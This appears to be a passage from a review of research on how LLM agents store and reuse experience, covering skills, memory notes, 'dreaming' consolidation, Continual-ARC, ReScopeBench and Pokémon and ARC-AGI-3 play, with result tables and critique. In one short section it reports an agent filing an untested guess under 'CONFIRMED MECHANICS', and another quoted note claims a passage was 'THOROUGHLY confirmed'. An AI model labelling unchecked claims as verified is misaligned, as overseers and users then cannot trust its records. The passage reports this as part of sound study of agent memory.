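Counts of how often an agent uses a skill are most informative alongside a test that removes or replaces the skill. Recuris includes a partial test of this kind. It rebuilt one memory without its procedure skills, or without its largest skill, and success barely changed. So frequent use didn't mean that any particular skill was necessary.

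### Rules that stop holding

In the tests so far, the stored experience was old but still accurate. Tang and colleagues also blocked a passage that at least one demonstration had used, but always left another route open. The agent had four demonstrations per case and started from a new position.

| | Success, route open (%) | Success, route blocked (%) | Tried the blocked passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
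| No demonstrations | 22 | 10 | 65 |
| Full record | 48 | 28 | 71 |
| Matching segment | 66 | 37 | 63 |
| Summary | 44 | 17 | 80 |
| General advice | 17 | 4 | 59 |

The summary worked well when the starting point moved, but it did badly here. With a summary, the agent kept only 39% of its earlier success, compared with 45% for an agent with no demonstrations, and it entered the blocked passage most often. Once there, the robot still finished the task 15% of the time with a summary and about 30% with either kind of record. Perhaps a summary presents a route as a fact about the building, while a record includes views and moves that help the agent rejoin the path elsewhere. The experiment can't confirm this. It also kept every memory fixed, so no agent could remove the route that had failed.

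*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, a set of 18 simulated workplaces, from cinema booking to hospital records, with 352 tasks in streams of 16 to 32. The agent starts without knowing how things are organised or which rules apply. It saves what it learns about organisation as memory notes and what it learns about rules as skills. At 26 points in the streams, something changes without notice. In the carbon-credit workplace, for example, the rules for two kinds of claim change before the ninth task, while the other rules stay the same.

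This tests whether an agent can tell how much of what it learned still applies. The agent should notice an unexpected result, correct the two affected rules and leave the others alone. If it ignores the change, it will keep breaking the two new rules. Distrusting all its notes would also lose it the rules that still hold, and its limited budget stops it from looking everything up again. MERIT's updated refund amounts were a simpler version of this problem, since only one value changed and the user announced it.

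Twenty models went through every stream twice, once keeping what they had saved and once with it wiped between tasks. A program graded the work on a scale from 0 to 100. A model judge compared the saved notes with a private list of what was currently true, and a second judge agreed with about 99% of its decisions. Five of the models give an idea of the spread:

| | Score without experience | Score with experience | Score on the first task after a change | Needed updates saved by the end of that task (%) |
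|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 | 81 | 50 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 78 | 42 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 | 75 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 62 | 38 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

Over all twenty models, the average score was 18 without experience and 60 with it, and it dropped to 36 on the first task after a change. Even then every model scored above its own average without experience, so a partly outdated memory was probably still worth having. (The tasks differ, which makes the comparison rough.)

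The 42-point gain is weak evidence about skills themselves. The budgets make it hard to succeed without prior knowledge, and much of what carries over is identifiers and locations. The agent could also search its complete past records, and there was no run with those records alone.

Huang and colleagues analysed the saved notes in 487 cases where an agent had correctly recorded the items that were about to change and at least one related item that wasn't. Agents had saved 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Over the same four tasks, they kept 88–91% of what was still true. Agents therefore seldom discard good lessons along with bad ones, but they are slow to correct the bad ones, partly because a task may not reveal the new information straight away.

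But agents don't always record new information correctly after seeing it. In the file-management workplace, the tools had shown agents the replacements for 118 outdated items by the tenth task, but 26 of these were missing or wrong in the notes. Fourteen of the 26 had been correct earlier. One small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the new folder identifiers into its memory notes but left the old ones in a skill file, so the two contradicted each other.

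Outdated procedures may also be harder to repair than outdated locations. Changing either where things are or which tools do a job at first cut the advantage from experience by about 36 points. By the fourth affected task, the loss had shrunk to almost nothing for locations and to 9 points for tools. Only two workplaces had a change of tools, so this needs a larger test.

### When a lesson misleads

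An agent can also apply a true lesson too widely. In one of the clinical-records tasks in ReScopeBench, agents had to correct four forms within a budget of 17 units. Each correction took two units and each check of a record took five. Every model had already saved the information it needed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all four forms without checking any records, using eight units. GPT-5.4 had saved a warning that one record's identifier had once failed. It checked three records, which used 15 units and left enough for only one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had a similar warning, but it checked only the record in question and corrected all four forms.

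The warning was sound, and the two agents differed in how broadly they applied it. The refund agent habitually checked the current rule before acting, which can take a lot of work when an agent can't tell which rules are in doubt.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing 528 sets of matched runs. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill. Typically the skill's advice was reasonable, but the agent followed it mechanically, overlooked a condition, or relied on an assumption that no longer held. The same label was also given to 0.8% of runs that had no skill to misapply, which roughly indicates the labelling error. Because the category combines misuse with neglect, it doesn't show how often skills did harm.

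Recuris measured harm more directly by varying when skills reach the model. With the tracking list and no skills, the agent solved 82.0% of the retail tasks. It solved 83.6% when the harness supplied the one matching skill just as the agent drafted a change. When the harness put all the tool skills into the context on every turn and left the choice to the model, success fell to 65.6%, even though the skills were worded identically. The agent made 61% of the required database changes, compared with 82%, and used more tokens for each success.

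## Returning puzzles and unseen puzzles (Continual-ARC)

The agents tested so far kept their experience in notes, records or code, while their models' weights stayed fixed. Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, gives the same test to such agents and to a model whose weights change as it works. Its puzzles are abstract, so an agent gains little from its model's prior knowledge of refunds or databases.

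The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how quickly a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI Series*, an introduction by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the latest edition of ARC, calls this "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The solver works out the rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and applies it to a new input. In an invented example, every input contains several shapes, and the output keeps only the largest one and colours it red. Solving such puzzles takes a basic grasp of objects and counting but no expertise.

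### A new grid on every visit

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests the same rules repeatedly, whereas ARC tests each rule once. It uses Re-ARC, a set of programs that can generate any number of new grids for the 400 training rules in ARC's first edition. The stream has 200 puzzles, made from 25 of these rules with eight new grids each. At most four rules are active at a time. The agent sees each rule in bursts of about three puzzles, with a median gap of five puzzles between bursts and a longest gap of 141.

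Value recall fails when a puzzle returns with fresh grids. If the largest shape was an L last time, the correct answer was a red L, and an agent that submits that answer for the new grid will be wrong. To benefit from the earlier visit, the agent must have kept the rule or some examples of it.

Each puzzle comes with a label that stays the same whenever its rule returns, so the agent can tell which notes apply. This makes the test easier than real work, where Ms Okafor's message arrives without a "damaged goods" label. Lenton and colleagues supply the label because recognising a familiar kind of puzzle is a separate skill from remembering how to solve it. The input grid alone also doesn't determine the rule. The same grid can be valid for an ARC rule that enlarges every cell into a block and for another that places a copy of the whole grid wherever the most frequent colour appears.

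The agent starts each puzzle with only the label and the input grid. It can request up to eight demonstrations (pairs of input and output grids), or submit an answer and learn only whether it is correct. Each demonstration and each wrong answer adds a penalty of 1. After eight wrong answers, the puzzle ends unsolved and the total penalty is 16, however many demonstrations the agent requested.

A frozen test in two parts follows the stream. One part has 100 fresh grids for the 25 known rules, and the other has 100 puzzles from ARC's evaluation set, whose rules the stream never used. The agent starts every test puzzle with its store or weights as they were at the end of the stream. If the agent has saved one program per rule, it should need less feedback only on the known rules, whereas if it has become better at solving puzzles, it should need less on both parts.

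Lenton and colleagues call improvement on known rules "memorization" and improvement on unseen rules "generalization". Memorization corresponds loosely to a task-specific procedure, because an agent can also save money by keeping old demonstrations and working out the rule again each time, which is example reuse. Generalization corresponds to a transferable skill with a narrow range, since the unseen puzzles are still ARC puzzles in the same format. Some transfer should be possible because Re-ARC builds all 400 training rules from one library of 160 small functions, such as filling cells or shifting objects, and 53 of these each appear in the programs for at least ten rules.

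### Budget used, share learned and share saved

If an agent submits $w_i$ wrong answers and buys $d_i$ demonstrations on puzzle $i$, its charge $c_i$ and the percentage of the budget it uses, $u_i$, are

$$c_i = \begin{cases} w_i + d_i & \text{if it solves the puzzle} \\ 16 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases} \qquad u_i = 100\,\frac{c_i}{16}$$

An agent that requests two demonstrations and submits two wrong answers before the right one uses 4 units, or 25% of the budget. The budget used, $U$, is the average of $u_i$ over a set of puzzles, and lower is better.

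As in Continual Learning Bench, a memory-free control separates learning from prior ability. Call its budget use $U_0$. Call $U^*$ the budget use of a perfect memory, which pays the control's charge on the first visit to each rule and nothing afterwards. The share learned over the stream is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

Take an invented stream with two rules and four visits to each:

| | Charge on each first visit | Charge on each later visit | Budget used |
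|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free control | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Agent with memory | 4 | 2 | 15.6% |
| Perfect memory | 4 | 0 | 6.25% |

The agent has learned $(25 - 15.6)/(25 - 6.25) = 0.5$ of what it could have.

For each part of the frozen test, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

If the control uses 25% of the budget on known rules and the agent uses 10%, the agent has saved 0.6 of what the control used. If they use 50% and 45% on unseen rules, it has saved 0.1. This share doesn't measure how well the agent plays. For example, going from 2% of the budget to 1% saves half, while going from 100% to 90% saves a tenth.

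### What each learner keeps

Most of the experiments use two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, and a harness called prime-agent that lets them write and run code.

| Learner | What it keeps from one puzzle to the next |
|---|---|
| Memory-free control | Nothing |
| Demonstration cache | Every demonstration it has bought, to see again for free |
| Program library | The demonstrations, plus a Python program for each rule that reproduces them |
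| Harness as shipped | Whatever the agent decides to save |
| Harness with expert guidance | The same, with instructions to write, check, save and reuse a program for each rule |
| Trained weights | A small set of added weights, trained between puzzles |

Each learner has its own memory-free control. The cache and the program library run without the harness.

The demonstration cache is the most useful baseline because it plays the same role for puzzles as a raw-trajectory control does for skills. It stores examples but not the rule, so the model has to work out the rule again on every visit. Its saving comes only from not having to obtain the same examples twice. A learner that saves much more than this has probably stored something more useful than examples.

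### Large savings on known rules only

| Share saved | GLM, known rules | GLM, unseen rules | Qwen, known rules | Qwen, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Program library | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Harness as shipped | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Harness with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights | not run | not run | 0.57 | 0.29 |

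On known rules, GLM saved far more with stored programs than with stored examples, whether the library or the guided agent wrote the programs. This is good evidence of task-specific procedures, because a stored program gives the right answer for grids generated after it was written. When the agent decided for itself what to store, it did worse than the cache with either model. GLM's as-shipped result also varied across three runs of the same stream, which gave 0.12, 0.29 and 0.37. The combined estimate was 0.25, about half of what the cache saved over three runs.

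Even so, GLM used less of the budget on known rules in the harness as shipped (19.2%) than with the cache (21.7%). The harness does much better from the start because the agent can test a rule in code before it submits an answer, so there is less budget left to save.

None of the savings on unseen rules in the GLM columns is clearly above zero. The guided harness's saving of 0.07 has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.16, and repeating the experiment showed how much such a figure can depend on when the control was run. The company serving GLM changed its set-up after the first run. The saving across all three guided runs was 0.10 when Lenton and colleagues compared them with the first week's control, but only 0.01 when they compared each run with a control from the same week. A memory-free control therefore needs to run alongside the agent, at least when a third party serves the model.

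The harness as shipped may be a small exception. GLM's own notes saved 0.08 (interval 0.03 to 0.12) over 33 plays of the unseen puzzles, after three separate runs of the same stream. The claim in the paper's main results that no harness method generalised measurably is slightly too strong, though the abstract's "little or nothing" is accurate.

The saved programs might have failed to transfer because each one covered a whole rule, so Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to save small reusable functions instead and build each program from them. By the end of the stream, its library had 75 functions, and all 25 programs imported it. But 21 of the programs were a single call to a function containing the entire solution, and only one function served more than one program, so GLM was still storing one procedure per rule.

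GLM then received the 131 Re-ARC functions behind the stream's rules. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles and did not spend any less. The experiment had limited room to show a benefit, because a model still needs demonstrations to discover an unseen rule. The control spent 2.60 per unseen puzzle, including 1.86 on demonstrations. If it needs at least one demonstration, any memory could save at most about 0.62 per puzzle.

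Results on ARC's harder second edition were similar. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the program library saved 0.92 on known rules and the guided harness saved 0.66. Neither saved anything on unseen rules. Lenton and colleagues haven't trained weights on that edition.

### Rules that didn't reach the agent

GLM did poorly with the harness as shipped, even though it saved 106 notes in the first run, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types. Prime-agent shows the agent at most six notes at the start of a session, and it selects them without any information about which puzzle is coming. In 154 cases, GLM faced a puzzle whose rule it had already written down, but the relevant note was among the six in only 40 of them.

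| GLM's returns to a rule it had saved | Returns | Solved | Demonstrations bought | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note shown at the start | 40 | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| Note not shown | 114 | 108 | 2.11 | 23.7% |

GLM spent less than half as much with the note as without it. Without it, GLM spent nearly as much as the memory-free control did on its returns (24.7%). This comparison is more trustworthy than those in which an agent chooses when to open a skill, because here the harness made the choice without seeing the puzzle. The choice still isn't a random draw, because GLM rewrote some rules up to nine times, and a rule with more entries probably had a better chance of appearing.

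The commercial model GPT-6 Luna ran in three harnesses with their default settings. None produced measurable savings, each for a different reason. In prime-agent, a note persists after its session only if the agent marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Hermes often left methods in transcripts in PAST-Bench, but here it loaded its skills nearly every time a puzzle returned. Those skills mostly held general advice about solving puzzles, and the agent ran code much less often than it did without memory. OpenClaw has a scheduled process that promotes a memory to its permanent file once the agent has searched for it often enough. The agent seldom searched, so the process never promoted anything.

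(These weren't entirely fair trials of the products. Some of prime-agent's add-on skills failed to load, and the experimenters had left OpenClaw's memory search unconfigured. Repeating parts of the experiment with these problems fixed made no clear difference.)

Asking the agents to save to memory liberally after every puzzle helped in prime-agent, where GPT-6 Luna at its high reasoning setting then saved 0.42 on known rules. It didn't help much in OpenClaw, where the agent wrote 84 notes, 50 of them named after a particular puzzle, and read the right one on 1 of 131 returns. With expert guidance, which also tells the agent where to look, the model saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. So the model could write and use a good procedure in each harness, but it didn't choose to, and the harnesses' own instructions didn't prompt it to.

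Qwen also had trouble using procedures it had found. In one set of runs, GLM played the stream first as a teacher and left its programs for Qwen. Both models had the expert guidance. Qwen opened the right program for 30 of the last 50 puzzles. The program gave the correct output for 27 of those, but Qwen solved only 17 of the 27. MERIT's agents failed in the same way when they retrieved the right refund amount but didn't act on it.

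### Training on a teacher's moves

GLM also teaches the trained-weights learner, but without leaving notes. Qwen plays a puzzle in prime-agent. For each point Qwen reached in the game, GLM then writes the reply it would have given there, including its reasoning. Training adjusts Qwen's added weights to make that reply more likely. This method, called DAgger, improves on copying an expert's games because the student gets corrections for the situations its own mistakes lead to. From the 24th puzzle on, a round of training follows each puzzle.

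By the end, Qwen had trained on 21,047 of the teacher's replies, at a cost of about $1,250. It solved 49% of the unseen puzzles, compared with 19% for the untrained model in the same harness. It was also the only learner to save a substantial share on unseen rules. With 50 rules from two simulated users, that saving rose from 0.29 to 0.40. With 100 rules from four users, it was 0.39 at first and 0.46 after Lenton and colleagues retrained the model on all the collected replies at once. More users also meant more training data, so the greater variety of rules may not fully explain the gains.

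Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen did worse in prime-agent than with no harness at all, and on about two thirds of the test puzzles it stopped giving readable commands, which ended the attempt. The share of unseen puzzles it solved under different conditions gives an idea of how much this matters:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| In the harness, untrained | 13–26% |
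| In the harness, untrained, with a page of playing advice | 22–33% |
| Without the harness, untrained | about 32% |
| In the harness, trained | 47–52% |

The teacher read the same page of advice while writing its replies, so that text alone can't explain the third and fourth percentages. The trained model's saving falls from 0.29 to roughly 0.17 when measured against Qwen without a harness. Lenton and colleagues conclude that the model also learned "something fundamental about ARC itself".

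That is likely but not certain. A model that knows how to use the harness can write code to check its guesses. With no memory in either case, GLM solved about 78% of the unseen puzzles without the harness and 94% with it. Qwen could therefore have exceeded its own 32% partly by learning to use the harness properly. Running the trained model without the harness would help test this. If it still solved many more than 32%, it would have learned something about the puzzles.

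The teacher also matters, because the skill Qwen applied to the unseen puzzles came largely from GLM, which could already solve most of them. Qwen didn't have to learn it from its own successes and failures. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen only on the outcomes of its own games, it won a few early on and then stopped improving. Even after learning from GLM, Qwen remained far behind it, using 60% of the budget on unseen puzzles compared with about 20% for GLM with no memory.

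### Are stored notes a kind of learning?

In their April position paper *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that agent memory systems do not provide true memory. An agent's behaviour can change because its weights change or because different text appears in its context. Every common memory system changes only the context, whether it stores conversations, reflections or skills. They consider this lookup, and say that calling it memory is a "category error". They compare it to a diary, which helps only when its owner thinks of opening it and finds a similar enough case. They call the result a frozen novice, a model that starts each session with more stored text but the same ability.

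Xu and colleagues draw on a well-known study in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, and experts grouped them by principles, such as conservation of energy. They argue that becoming an expert means reorganising what one knows, and that a model with fixed weights can't do this.

Their formal argument concerns combinations. Suppose a shop has $k$ conditions that can affect a refund, such as "damaged" or "bought as a gift", and a special rule decides what happens when two of them apply together. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs. An agent with $n$ stored pairs handles those correctly, and it gets at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the others right by reasoning from the examples it retrieves. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, it needs

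$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

With 20 conditions there are 190 pairs. If the agent gets 40% of new pairs right, it needs at least $(0.5/0.6) \times 190$, or 159, stored pairs to reach a target of 90%. If a model learns the underlying rule through training, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is and doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

Most of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its assumptions that training finds the rule and that reading examples doesn't. An agent that got 90% of new pairs right from a few examples would need no stored pairs to reach the target. The paper's main text says that no increase in context size can close the gap, but its corrected appendix withdraws this claim and says the result holds only as long as the model's measured accuracy on new combinations stays below the target.

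Continual-ARC is a reasonable place to test the argument, since its unseen rules recombine functions from the known ones. The fairest comparison uses the same student and the same teacher throughout and varies only how the teaching reaches the student:

| What Qwen received from GLM | Saved, known rules | Saved, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the harness, no guidance | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Programs and notes, guidance for both | 0.34 | −0.05 |
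| The same, plus a letter of advice in every prompt | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| The same, with every saved file in every prompt | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Training on GLM's replies | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for Xu and colleagues' claim. Qwen was given all 71 of the teacher's files, so it could no longer overlook a note. It did as well as the trained model on known rules but still saved nothing measurable on unseen ones. GLM wrote the letter to record whatever would help most with future puzzles, including unseen ones, but the letter didn't help with unseen puzzles either.

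But the two kinds of teaching differed in content as well as in form. The files contained about 89,000 tokens, mostly finished programs for 25 rules. The training replies contained 21.3 million tokens and showed GLM reasoning through puzzles, often from positions where Qwen had gone wrong. Qwen might have failed on unseen rules because the files contained almost nothing about how to find a rule. Lenton and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to what these learners stored. A closer comparison would put a selection of GLM's reasoning in the prompt and train a second copy of Qwen on the same selection.

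The results count against the stronger parts of the argument. Xu and colleagues describe lookup as a table from inputs already seen to stored outputs. A saved program works on any grid its rule applies to, so it isn't such a table, and programs gave the largest savings on known rules. GLM also solved about 94% of the unseen puzzles with fixed weights and no memory, after seeing a few demonstrations of each, so for this model the theorem's assumption fails at any ordinary target. Xu and colleagues would reply that the demonstrations only activate rules the model learned in training, which is hard to rule out for public puzzles. Changing the weights also doesn't guarantee learning, as training Qwen on its own results showed.

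Notes can transfer to other kinds of unseen tasks, even if they fail to on puzzles. Recuris raised success on unseen customer-service tasks without changing the weights, mostly through a habit of keeping track of unfinished requests, which is easy to state and enforce. Working out the rule behind a strange grid may be harder to teach in writing, like swimming in Ryle's argument, at least to a model as weak as Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the Continual-ARC runs used small or inexpensive models on the easiest of ARC's three editions, and a stronger model might get more from the same notes.

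*Cortex* (2026) trains models on the effects of a piece of context, such as an agent's past experience or a description of a new programming interface, then removes the context and measures what fraction of the improvement remains. This fraction is called the consolidation rate. If notes raise an agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, and after training it reaches 55% without them, the consolidation rate is 15/20, or 75%. The training starts from the same text that the agent would otherwise read, which avoids the mismatch between GLM's files and its replies.

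Xu and colleagues propose that an agent keep its notes as a store for recent and exact details and periodically train its weights on selected experience, much as the brain is thought to consolidate memories during sleep. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) presents a fast version of this. A second network converts each session into a small adapter for the main model in a single pass, with no training at that point, and a separate buffer keeps the exact record. The paper reports that the adapter and the buffer are complementary. For the refund agent, this division would leave Ms Okafor's customer number in the store and put the habit of checking the current rule into the weights.

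## What agents write down in long games (Pokémon Red and ARC-AGI-3)

Notes have one practical advantage over trained weights because a person can read them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) predicts that this will keep readable memory useful even as context windows grow. Its agent records events in one file, which it can add to but not rewrite, and keeps durable knowledge in another. After each reset, the agent sees the full knowledge file but only a one-line summary of each event.

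Reading a memory store shows what an agent chose to keep, which a score can't. In the refund example, the entries might be of four kinds:

| Entry | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived cracked on Monday | Observation | Read Monday's trajectory |
| Ms Okafor's customer number is 40718 | Value | Look in the customer database |
| Get the photograph first, then refund | Plan | See whether the agent later did this |
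| Kitchenware refunds need a photograph: two failed without one, five went through with one | Tested rule | Read those seven trajectories |

An entry may still not affect what the agent does. Checking this requires tracing the entry to a later decision and, ideally, changing the entry to see whether the decision changes too.

### Two folders of Pokémon notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, examines the notes of the company's own Claude models. Some of them played Pokémon Red, a long video game in which the player crosses a large map and earns badges by beating gym leaders. Each model started with a memory folder it could read and change. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) and InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) report what two of the folders held after about 10,000 steps:

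| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

(The figure of nine files for Fable 5, which also circulates, leaves out the main file, global.md.)

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. The game kept changing, so these notes went out of date, and the model spent more and more effort on them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth "main" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game.

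Fable 5 didn't write down what the screen already showed, such as its money and position. Its main file held the current goal, plans for the gyms and rules for using the memory, and the other files held routes and strategies. "Plans and tested rules" fairly describes most of this, though a route through a particular cave is closer to a stored value.

Some of the rules had also been tested very little. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses, and the next attempt worked. It then saved a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. Chance affects whether a ball works, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the rhythm mattered. A reader sorting the folder would probably still count this entry as a tested rule.

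The folders differ strikingly, but we can't tell from them whether better notes won the extra badges, because the model changed too. *On getting unstuck* attributes Claude's eventual victory in the game to many improvements together, including in memory, spatial reasoning and the tools around the model. Claude also had knowledge that didn't come from its notes. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported that an early version already knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which to beat them. A stronger player may also need fewer notes. Swapping the folders would help settle this. If Fable 5 played just as well from Sonnet 3.7's 413 files, the notes would explain little of its lead. Anthropic is also reporting on its own products, with only one folder from each model.

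### Rules about a database

Anthropic also used the database environment from Continual Learning Bench, where an agent has to discover odd column names and units. Every question began in a fresh session, and only the memory folder carried over. After answering, the model learned the correct answer and could write a note. The notes differed by model:

| Model | What the notes held |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Untested guesses, spread over many files |
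| Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with the checked facts marked |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls |

Park (2026) reports in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that with memory, the average reward rose from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5 and from 0.655 to 0.838 for the newer Opus 5.5. The reward counts unused queries, so if every answer was right, Opus 5.5 went from using about five of its 15 queries per question to using between two and three.

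This is a memory-free control, so the gains are better evidence than the Pokémon badges, but they still don't show how much comes from recall and how much from method. Many of the useful "rules" in this environment are facts about one database, such as electronics prices being in cents, and Opus 5 kept earlier answers alongside its rules.

When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the gain from memory. Their notes on successes must therefore have mattered, but those notes could have contained confirmed answers, column names or sound ways of checking a query. A more informative test would let one model save rules but no answers, and another save answers but no rules.

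Sonnet 4.6 had a simpler problem. Like Continual-ARC's agents, it often didn't read its notes. It opened them before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when it was told to read its notes first and test its explanations of errors. (Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641 for an "older model", presumably Sonnet 4.6.) The instruction changed both habits at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from reading and how much from testing.

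### What dreaming changed

An agent that takes notes during a task has to guess what will matter later. Between sessions, in a process called "dreaming", a model compares the notes with the full records, corrects mistakes and reorganises what is left. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents* (2026) describes this as verifying and enriching memory. The name comes from the way brains replay experiences during sleep, but dreaming changes only the stored text, not the model's weights.

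The Pokémon experiments include a test of one wrong entry. Mt. Moon is a cave system with a western entrance and an eastern exit. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route, and the player can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was east of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it therefore believed it had already crossed, marked Mt. Moon as done, and soon fell off the ledge.

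The fall could have exposed the mistake, but the navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude concluded that it had just walked too far west. This is one way a bad entry can do the lasting damage Du warns of, because the agent interprets new evidence in light of it.

Anthropic then ran dreaming on the folder. Claude compared its notes with the session record, found the error and rewrote the notes. With the corrected notes, it walked back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached Cerulean City. It never reached the city with the uncorrected notes. It returned to the earlier route three times, proposed to stop, and then retreated to the previous town for supplies after an automatic reply told it to continue.

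This is much better evidence than the two folders, because the same model started from the same notes and only the revision differed. But it's a single pair of runs, and dreaming may have improved other notes besides the landmark. Someone could isolate the entry's effect by changing only "east" to "west" by hand and running both versions several times. Even that would only test value recall, since the entry gives the location of a building.

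Dreaming can also turn records into a wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects. Claude built one from about 350,000 files of a software company, over 128 sessions. It was then tested on 25 questions about the files' contents, which test recall from a better-organised store. Its answers met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and search together, and 53% with search alone.

A legal task is more relevant to whether distillation loses detail. Several agents summarised contract terms in one shared wiki table, and a brief written from the wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts. Under revised instructions, one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, and the brief covered all 57. Quoting probably helped, but the revision also stopped the agents from overwriting one another's table entries. Keeping every detail can also defeat the purpose of distillation.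 In another task, the wiki grew to 203 KB for ten documents that totalled 115 KB.

### Rules in prose and rules in code

Dreaming found the misplaced building by comparing a sentence with a record, which takes a model's judgement. If the agent writes a rule as a program, it can make the comparison by running the program instead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that does this.

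ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive edition of the ARC puzzles. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has seven actions and a reset. There are no instructions or stated goal, and the only feedback is a score that rises when the player clears a level. The next level keeps the controls but may change the layout, objects and winning condition, so Wu and colleagues treat each level as a new task.

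Their first agent kept its memory in prose. Over many rounds of summarising, it compressed 2,416 entries into 106. Along the way it saw a bar on the screen, inferred that the game limited its moves, and filed this guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS". From then on it treated the limit as established. Whether the guess was right matters less here than the heading, which certified a check that the agent hadn't made. (An observer of an early Pokémon run, in *So how well is Claude playing Pokemon*, quotes a similarly emphatic note that Claude had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier.)

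The later agent writes Python scripts as well as notes. The harness records every action and every resulting grid in a log, which the agent can read but not alter. Suppose a script contains a function $f$ that predicts the next grid from the current grid $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The agent can run it on every recorded step and count the errors:

$$E = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[f(s_t, a_t) \neq s_{t+1}\big]$$

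The bracketed term is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. For example, an agent's rule might be that ACTION2 moves a marker two cells down. The log has 40 uses of ACTION2, and the rule predicts 37 of them correctly. In the other three, the marker was against a wall, so the agent revises the rule to account for walls and tests it on the log again. Testing on the log doesn't lower the score, because only actions in the game count against it.

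A sentence such as "ACTION2 moves the marker down" can be just as true, but the agent has to translate it into a program before it can run this test. The test covers only situations in the log, and a rule that fits every step of one level may fail on the next. Wu and colleagues' study explains why code is easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much the checking adds to the score, because they didn't run matched agents with prose and code.

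### What survives a new level

Wu and colleagues tracked the scripts across seven runs. The three runs with Claude Opus 5 cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels, the one with Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and the three with the small model Qwen3.8-27B cleared 34 to 42. Wu and colleagues decline to rank the runs because they also differed in prompts and settings.

| What happened to a script after its level ended | Scripts | Share |
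|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote a new version | 523 | 23% |
| The agent reused it or copied a function from it, without a new version | 70 | 3% |
| The agent abandoned it | 1,726 | 74% |

Most scripts had details of their own level built in, so they looked little like a library of growing, reusable skills. One script set the board to 19 rows and 19 columns, which made it useless on the next board. When the agent rewrote a script, it tended to keep the general part. In one game, it rewrote its simulator, keeping five functions that encoded the rules and replacing four that described the old level's pieces and goal.

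Such files make it unusually easy to see the difference between a value and a method. In the game m0r0, the action that brings two markers together changes direction between levels. All three Opus 5 runs carried the old direction into level 5, where it was wrong. Two of them then made the direction a parameter that the agent must set each time it runs the script. At level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run corrected the fixed value instead, carried the correction into level 6 and failed again. The function that takes the direction as a parameter is a task-specific procedure, while the direction itself is a value the agent has to look up afresh.

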